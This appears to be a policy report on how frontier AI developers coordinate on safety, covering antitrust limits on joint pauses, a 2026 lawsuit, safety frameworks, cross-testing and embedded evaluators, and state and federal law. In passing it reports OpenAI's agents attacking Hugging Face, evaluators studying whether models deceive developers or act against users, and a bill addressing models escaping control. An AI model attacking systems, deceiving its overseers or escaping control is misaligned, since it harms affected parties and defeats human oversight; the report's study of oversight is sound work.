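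Companies may also misjudge their rivals. They would have to work out how capable a rival's model is and how well its developer protects it, including through measures it keeps private. Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company that wants to save money or release a model sooner also has a motive to decide that a rival is both capable and careless.

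Some pressures work the other way. Williams and colleagues note that a company that adds a safeguard against a risk and later removes it can hardly tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable. The companies could also limit the damage by applying such clauses only to the ability that the holdout's model provides, and by asking an outside evaluator to confirm the comparison. A fixed minimum that applied regardless of what rivals did would stop the decline at that point.

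A conditional commitment can also raise standards. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Like a minimum-participation rule, this condition means Anthropic doesn't have to go first. But if every developer makes such an offer and they can't verify what the others are doing, none of them will slow down.

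### Why rivals can't simply bind each other

A binding contract could stop members from leaving or relaxing their safeguards, but it could also break American antitrust law. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the justification. The classic example is an agreement among competitors to limit output, and a joint pause could look like one.

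The legal risk depends on the details. Felstead compares three versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing, in which one model's failed test leads several developers to pause:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products.
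- The developers agree with each other to pause. This carries the most risk, because they have promised to restrict what they supply.

The features that would keep members from leaving would therefore also be evidence against them in court. A written promise, a duty to notify rivals, compliance checks and penalties for breaking the promise would all help show that competitors had made an agreement and what its terms were.

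A safety purpose may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that prevents a catastrophe, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

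### The lawsuit over the September proposals

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the SpaceX unit that makes Grok) in a federal court in California. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, so that subscribers pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have produced. They want damages and an order to end the alleged agreement, and hope to represent other subscribers nationwide.

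The plaintiffs rely heavily on the essay and the replies that the other three companies' leaders posted the same day. They also point to the July statement on pacing, which executives at several of the companies signed, and allege that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since then. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

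The companies can argue that endorsing an essay is not the same as agreeing to slow down. None of the public replies set a speed limit or a date. This vagueness made the endorsements weak evidence of a real slowdown, but it helps the companies in court. Evidence of specific promises in the working group would do more damage to their defense. The plaintiffs also concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected the products they pay for.

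By 3 October all four companies had received the complaint and had until mid-October to respond. The court had not certified a class, and it scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. Whatever the result, the case shows that companies can be sued over a slowdown before they have agreed on any limits.

### Exemptions, guidance and law

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies could begin the work without waiting for one, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They could both be right, because Altman was talking about giving people confidence in safety practices, which is legally much easier than agreeing to limit how fast companies develop AI.

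*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt to change the law. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to shut out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

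The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown would protect the leading developers from competition with one another as well as protect the public from AI. One expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said industries had long used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department expects to challenge a planned arrangement.

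Miller also thinks, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of shared tests, warnings about threats and technical standards. Guidance could make companies more confident about such work, but it would not prevent private lawsuits or remove the basic legal problem with an agreement to limit output.

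Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models pass a dangerous threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. The law would also solve the stability problem among the companies it covers, since none could leave. Until such a law exists, antitrust law discourages binding slowdowns, the agreements that most need something to keep companies from leaving. It pushes AI companies towards shared safety practices instead, which they have less reason to abandon anyway.

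### Musk and Meta change course

Two of the most reluctant developers became more cooperative in 2026. Before announcing xAI, Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He then stayed out of later calls for a slowdown until September 2026, when he endorsed Amodei's essay. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, but a year later Mark Zuckerberg helped start the White House Accord and drafted it.

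If this was tipping, the two companies joined because others had made joining more attractive. That doesn't fit Musk very well, because he replied before Altman and Hassabis did, though his reply may have made it easier for them to agree. Endorsing the essay also didn't commit xAI to anything. A developer that is behind has reason to welcome a slowdown by the leaders, and it can wait to see the terms before deciding whether to slow down too.

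Meta's change looks more like a response to less demanding terms. Meta had complained that the Code went further than European law, but the Accord isn't legally binding and Meta could shape its wording. Signing the Accord therefore doesn't show that Meta would now accept the terms it refused in 2025. Meta might still find it harder to reject stronger terms later, because that would mean leaving a group it had helped to create.

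Both companies may also have become more worried about AI after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and progress sped up. In the tipping example above, if the cost of a disaster rises by 30 percent, the safeguard is worth about 8.5 to a developer even when none of its rivals has it. Every developer would then have sufficient reason to adopt it independently, and all would do so at about the same time. An observer might wrongly think they were following each other.

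Coalitions that grew without changing their terms are better evidence of tipping. The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments both gained members this way, but their promises were fairly easy to keep from the start, so later members may have needed little persuasion. No group of leading developers has yet agreed to a burdensome slowdown and then attracted others on the same terms.

Microsoft and Amazon could provide a small test of how the coalition grows. If they sign the present text of the Accord because customers or officials have come to expect it, the existing members will have made it harder to stay out. They might instead sign only after the members weaken the text, in which case the coalition will have grown by lowering its requirements.

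## Whether members can show others that a safety practice works

A coalition can also influence developers that never join it by showing that a safeguard works and doesn't ruin the companies that use it.

### How an example is supposed to spread

Ideally, a few developers adopt a practice and others see what it requires and what it achieves. Objections to it then sound weaker, and the holdouts adopt it voluntarily or are required to, though each of these steps can fail.

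To show others that a safety practice works, at least one developer must be able to sustain it before rivals adopt it. Developers can do this with filters that block help with biological weapons, but probably not with a year's pause.

Outsiders then need to see whether the practice worked, which is difficult because a successful safeguard leaves little evidence. If a company adds a safety filter to its chatbot and nobody uses the chatbot to make a weapon, the filter may have stopped people or nobody may have tried. The company knows what the filter cost and how many customers complained, but it has commercial reasons not to share this.

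Showing that a safeguard is cheap will persuade a holdout only if cost is its real objection. It won't change the mind of a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary or that attracts users by having fewer restrictions. A small developer may also be unable to afford a safeguard that a rich one can.

Finally, someone has to put pressure on developers that refuse to adopt the practice. Researchers can decline their job offers, customers can buy from other companies, and governments can require the practice by law. A holdout can ignore the practice if none of these groups cares about it.

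### The race to the top

Amodei uses the phrase "Race to the Top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition spread them, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He says this idea led to the founding of Anthropic.

His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a practice he calls "X", he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

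Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and rivals' recruiters might give a different account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise a safety practice whether or not it matters to them. Rivals could then overestimate how many good researchers they are losing over it.

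Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company the most influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". The trade looks worse because Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind can still lead others to improve, though with less influence.

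The best reply is that rivals were racing anyway, so Anthropic should be blamed only for the speed it added. Amodei also says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, which would have reduced that added speed.

The disagreement is partly about how much a good example lowers risk and how much the extra speed needed to lead raises it. Suppose several developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a good example cuts that to 8 percent if the leader sets it or 9 percent if the second-place developer does. Leading is then the better choice only if the extra speed adds less than one percentage point to each developer's risk. If the practices are as weak as Mowshowitz thinks, the example might cut the risk only to 9.8 percent from the lead and 9.9 percent from second place, and almost any extra speed would add more risk than leading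 removes. Nobody has measured either effect.

### Safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks have spread further than any other practice Anthropic started. OpenAI published its own in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had adopted one by early 2026, and say many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

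The adoption of safety frameworks only partly followed who had signed the Seoul commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write a framework without joining the commitments, while several companies that had joined still had no framework in late 2025.

Governments were also pressing companies to publish safety frameworks. Britain asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. The deadline explains that timing better than Anthropic's example does. Anthropic still mattered because its framework had given governments something specific to ask for and companies a text to copy. California, New York and the European Union now require such frameworks, so new ones are even weaker evidence that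 one company's example influences others.

A company can publish a safety framework without making its models safer, so the safeguards it builds are better evidence that it has adopted a safety practice. Anthropic says some other companies have built filters against biological weapons similar to its own. Filters cost money and annoy customers, so a company that adopts them has done more than publish a document. But companies also adopted similar loopholes, such as marginal-risk clauses.

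Anthropic planned that when a model became dangerous enough to need new safeguards, it would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic could therefore show rivals that the filters were affordable, but not how much harm they prevented.

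The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy includes a promise that would make imitation more reliable. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard works better, it will make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund want other companies to promise the same. Anthropic would judge both the evidence and the cost itself, but a competitor with a better safeguard could at least point to a public promise.

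### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts.

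OpenAI and Anthropic have not gone much further than their 2025 exchange. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to a new agreement. It reached the contract stage and then fell through "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors. Elon Musk has proposed something similar, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", but neither man's company took part in the 2025 exchange.

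Ehsan suggests several obstacles to developers testing each other's models. A tester learns where its rival's model is weak and could use the model's answers for distillation. A written warning from a rival could also be expensive in court. Musk said a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a competitor had raised the alarm.

These are guesses about why the deal failed, but they would explain why the 2025 exchange was easier. It covered models that were already on sale, so each company could have questioned the other's models anyway, and any warning would have come after release. Testing unreleased models would give away more secrets and create more legal risk. The 2025 exchange showed that companies can test each other's released models, but it is little evidence that they could test unreleased ones, which is when testing could stop a dangerous release.

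Ehsan argues that voluntary testing is unstable because the first company to accept it creates a record of known risks, which a company that stays out avoids. However, a company that refuses testing also has less proof that it was careful.

A neutral tester could remove some of these obstacles. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. If such a body ran or commissioned tests, no developer would have to open its unreleased models to a rival. Neutral testing would not remove the legal risk of a written warning.

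### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside groups used to test models mostly just before they went on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

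Anthropic moved in stages towards showing others that its safety practices work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it showed METR an unredacted draft of its own risk assessment. The following May, METR (2026) found that a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

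METR's staff began working at Anthropic on 12 August 2026, a month before Amodei publicly promised embedded evaluators. By October Anthropic had given six of them company equipment and desks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026), which a smaller developer could hardly match.

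METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first report from inside the company. In it, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached that figure. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR was far from certain of its estimate and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

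METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. Readers of the public report could not have known how close to 2 Anthropic thought the figure was.

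Rivals and legislators can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep them secret, since publishing them might speed up the race, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment. METR was at least able to say that Anthropic had made the cuts and to describe what they affected.

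OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" on the same day as Amodei. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares two of these pilots with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Time inside | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks, equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Anthropic may remove any non-public information |
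| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and pre-approved staff | OpenAI may ask for cuts to confidential information. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, some internal tests and many records of past runs | OpenAI may ask for cuts. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

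METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

He welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded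 evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Limited access may already be hindering outside checks on safety practices. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the company's safeguards would detect it if they did.

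So a second company adopted the practice within about two months, but gave evaluators much less access than the first had. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI could still catch up, since it and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 and Anthropic also started with more limited reviews. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so those companies have some experience to build on.

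### Imitation or a common cause

Two companies can adopt the same practice without one copying the other. OpenAI had its own reasons to invite evaluators in, since its agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack and its employees were worried. It later presented the pilots as a way to keep its promises under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's September pledge. Anthropic's example probably influenced that pledge, which came within hours of Amodei's essay and promised the same kind of access. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have started a similar programme anyway.

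A better test would compare practices as well as companies. Suppose one developer prominently adopts a safeguard, and six of its ten rivals have it a year later. Suppose also that four of the ten adopted a second safeguard that cost about as much and that governments pushed for equally hard, but that no leading company had promoted. The developer's example would then account for roughly two of the six adoptions, and government pressure for the other four.

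Researchers could also test Amodei's account of recruitment. If it is right, companies that often lose candidates to Anthropic would copy its practices sooner than similar companies that seldom compete with it for staff. Records of why candidates turned down job offers would be more reliable than executives' memories. Independent testers would have to check the safeguards directly, for example by comparing how many dangerous requests each company's filters block, because a count of published policies would mostly measure whether companies had copied the written policies rather than the practices.

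In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which makes it possible to test whether other companies follow its example when it abandons a safety practice. If they do, companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's should weaken them more than companies that wrote their own.

### When a demonstration fails

A failed demonstration can persuade rivals that a practice is impossible, even when the trial was at fault. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that embedded evaluation can work. A well-run trial succeeds 80 percent of the time if the practice can work, and no trial succeeds if it can't. After a well-run trial fails, the company should lower its estimate to about 17 percent. But if the trial was so restricted that a workable practice would succeed only 30 percent of the time, the company should lower its estimate only to about 41 percent.

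Rivals can make that distinction only if they know how restricted the trial was. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If the pilot ends without a clear answer, readers should be able to tell whether Apollo found nothing or never got to look. By contrast, a third company considering cross-testing can't tell whether secrecy, legal risk or an ordinary quarrel ended the abandoned deal between OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't know which problem to solve.

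The size of the company matters too. If a rich leader succeeds with an expensive safeguard, a small rival can say that it lacks the money to do the same, but if the leader gives up, the rival has good reason to think it would also fail. Anthropic reduced this discouraging effect in February by separating the safeguards it could manage alone from those it couldn't. Other companies can copy the first group with some confidence, but they also have a defensible reason not to attempt the second.

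## Whether voluntary norms lead to law or take its place

A developer that isn't persuaded by the example of others may still have to obey a law. Agreements among other developers could make such a law more likely, or they could remove the reason for passing one.

People who expect voluntary agreements to lead to law point out that the agreements give legislators wording that companies have already tried, and evidence that companies can afford to follow it. Companies that have signed also have a reason to support a law, because it would impose the same costs on competitors that haven't. People who expect agreements to take the place of law think legislators act mainly under pressure from voters and campaigners. A promise from the industry can relieve that pressure, and usually costs companies less than a law would.

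### From the White House commitments to an executive order

In July 2023, companies promised the White House that they would test major models before release and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They said their commitments would last until regulations on the same issues came into force. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about its training plans, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. This applied whether or not a company had signed the commitments, so it could cover xAI as well as the signatories.

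President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The voluntary promises had quickly led to binding rules, but the next president could cancel those rules with a signature. The figure of 10²⁶ operations outlasted the order because state legislators later used it to decide which developers their laws would cover.

### From company frameworks to state laws

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The legislature noted in the law that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that some did not report enough. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but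 Verify*, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims.

The table compares the law with the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies had promised to publish these frameworks.

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Companies "set out thresholds" at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards | A company publishes its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
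| If safeguards fall short | The company does not develop or deploy the model | The company explains how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. It has no general duty to withhold the model |
| Who has to comply | Companies that signed | Any developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 binds every developer of that size, including any that signed nothing, and it adds a penalty. But it doesn't reach the smaller Seoul signatories in the same way, and it leaves out the most demanding part of the promise. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It had to explain the change but didn't need permission to make it.

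New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December in return for amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. Illinois has since passed a similar law. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Company practices shaped California's SB 53, which Ziosi credits with inspiring the other two, so the three laws are not independent evidence that company practices turn into law.

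Voluntary practice seems to have made these laws easier to pass but also limited what they require. Legislators could require frameworks without much resistance because the largest companies already had them. When legislators went beyond what companies already did, as with the two bans on releasing dangerous models, governors removed or vetoed the provision. Without the voluntary frameworks, the states might have passed stricter laws, but the veto of SB 1047 suggests that California would more likely have had no law.

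The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, which set general duties to assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models. The Code of Practice filled in the details in 2025 and calls for a safety and security framework much like the ones companies had been publishing since 2023. Company practice therefore influenced how the EU applies the Act, but it can't explain why the EU adopted it.

These laws reach many companies that stayed out of voluntary agreements, though not all of them.

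| Law | Holdouts it reaches | Developers it misses or can hardly reach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large American developers above the computing threshold, whatever they have signed | Chinese developers with no business in California. Developers with lower revenue have some duties but don't need a framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mostly the same companies | Mostly the same developers |
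| EU AI Act | Meta, which refused the Code, and Chinese developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe | Developers that don't offer their models in Europe, and people using copies they have already downloaded |

The European law has the widest reach because it applies to any company that offers its model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Regulators can therefore fine a Chinese developer that has European customers.

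### What members ask legislators for

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The company argued that developers might otherwise cut back on safety and disclosure to compete, and that a law would put them all on the same footing. Supporters of voluntary agreements hope members will have this motive for backing legislation.

Unlike Anthropic, which cited voluntary practice as a reason to bind every developer, OpenAI argued from its own commitments that developers who had already signed certain agreements should be exempt. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The request had a reasonable purpose, since companies waste effort proving the same thing to several governments. But it would also have let a company satisfy a state law by joining an agreement that the state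 didn't write.

A year later, Anthropic faced criticism over a bill it had designed. In October 2026, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check companies and their models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

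The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from SB 53, where they define the catastrophic risks that a company's framework must address. In Anthropic's draft, they would instead limit what the government could do. Officials could not use the bill to block a model that they expected to cause an attack injuring 40 people and doing $800 million of damage.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He also fears that passing a weak law while Congress is willing to act could prevent a stronger one later. Anthropic replied that the bill contained sensible policies it had been advocating openly since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company soon promised changes. The episode shows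 that a company can want its rivals bound by law and still prefer a law that leaves it plenty of discretion. Legislators who take their wording from a coalition's members should expect them to want both binding rules for rivals and discretion for themselves.

### How a promise can forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models how voluntary restraint can take the place of law. In the model, companies first decide how much to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether to organise and press for regulation. Organising takes time and money, so if companies have already done enough, consumers have too little left to gain to justify a campaign.

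Suppose, using invented figures, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and that a successful campaign for it would cost the public 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily provide safeguards worth slightly more than 6, the law would add slightly less than 4, so campaigning would no longer be worth the cost. The companies avoid the rest of the law's requirements, and the public is slightly better off than if it had campaigned and won.

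Forestalling a law can therefore be good for the public. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which everyone benefits, because nobody has to pay for a political fight. But the public has to judge the promises correctly. If it believes that safeguards worth 3 are worth 7, it will call off the campaign and end up with 3 instead of 6.

The economists also found that American companies' releases of toxic chemicals fell more where membership of conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation, was higher. This supports the claim that companies restrain themselves when they expect a law, but it doesn't directly show that their restraint prevented one.

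The same reasoning suggests that a partial coalition will find it harder to prevent a law than a whole industry would. Suppose the members in the example create 80 percent of the industry's risk. If they fully met the legal standard, their safeguards would be worth 8. To prevent the campaign, they must provide 6 of that 8, or three-quarters of the standard, while a complete coalition would need to provide only 60 percent. If the members create only half the risk, fully meeting the standard is worth just 5. A law would still add 5, which is more than the campaign costs, so the campaign goes ahead.

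Holdouts can also turn members into supporters of a law. In the 80 percent case, members already bear three-quarters of what the law would cost them, while the holdout bears none of its own costs. If they lose more business to the holdout than the remaining quarter would cost them, they would be better off with the law.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes reduce the demand for law. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often push for environmental rules. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

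That last result fits the calculation above, and it matters for AI because no safety agreement has included every important developer. An agreement that conspicuously lacks some of them should do less to satisfy people who want a law. The experiments are limited evidence about AI, however, because they dealt with environmental programmes, and answers in an experiment may not match what an activist or official does during a long political fight. Officials may also care more than voters about whether an agreement includes their own country's companies, in which case the absence of Chinese developers would weaken the effect less.

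### Washington on 29 September 2026

People who expect voluntary norms to lead to law and people who expect them to replace it can both cite the White House Accord. Its signatories left open the possibility of turning their promises into law. Basu says this keeps a tougher federal system possible, but also says the Accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of AI safety failures.

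On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory safety bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security.

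The evidence that the Accord killed the bill is weak, despite the suggestive timing. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that a federal standard had to address the growing number of state laws. He also described AI development as a race with China. These objections were familiar, and none depended on the companies' promises.

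AI legislation had also stalled in Congress before the executives' lunch. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported early that morning that talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had reached a standstill. About two weeks earlier, the Senate had blocked a Republican's attempt to pass a "kill switch" bill in the same way, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

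The better evidence that voluntary norms forestall law comes from the House. As Speaker Mike Johnson left the White House, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, but did not commit to any legislation. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The Accord clearly gave both men an answer to people demanding a law. But neither had been eager for one before. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, even though the companies' own leaders were asking for rules.

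Some senators drew the opposite lesson from the same events. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. Thom Tillis, a Republican, hoped that talks with the industry would show which "self-imposed regs" companies could work with, and perhaps lead to a kind of certification. He was describing a way for voluntary norms to become law, though companies would have a large say in what the law required.

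### Where federal legislation stands

Congress has become more active since the Accord. In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs wants a law under which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the fuller draft that followed with two other bills.

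| Bill | Who tests the models | Government's power | Other main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Set safety standards and block dangerous models | Can limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Makes developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others |
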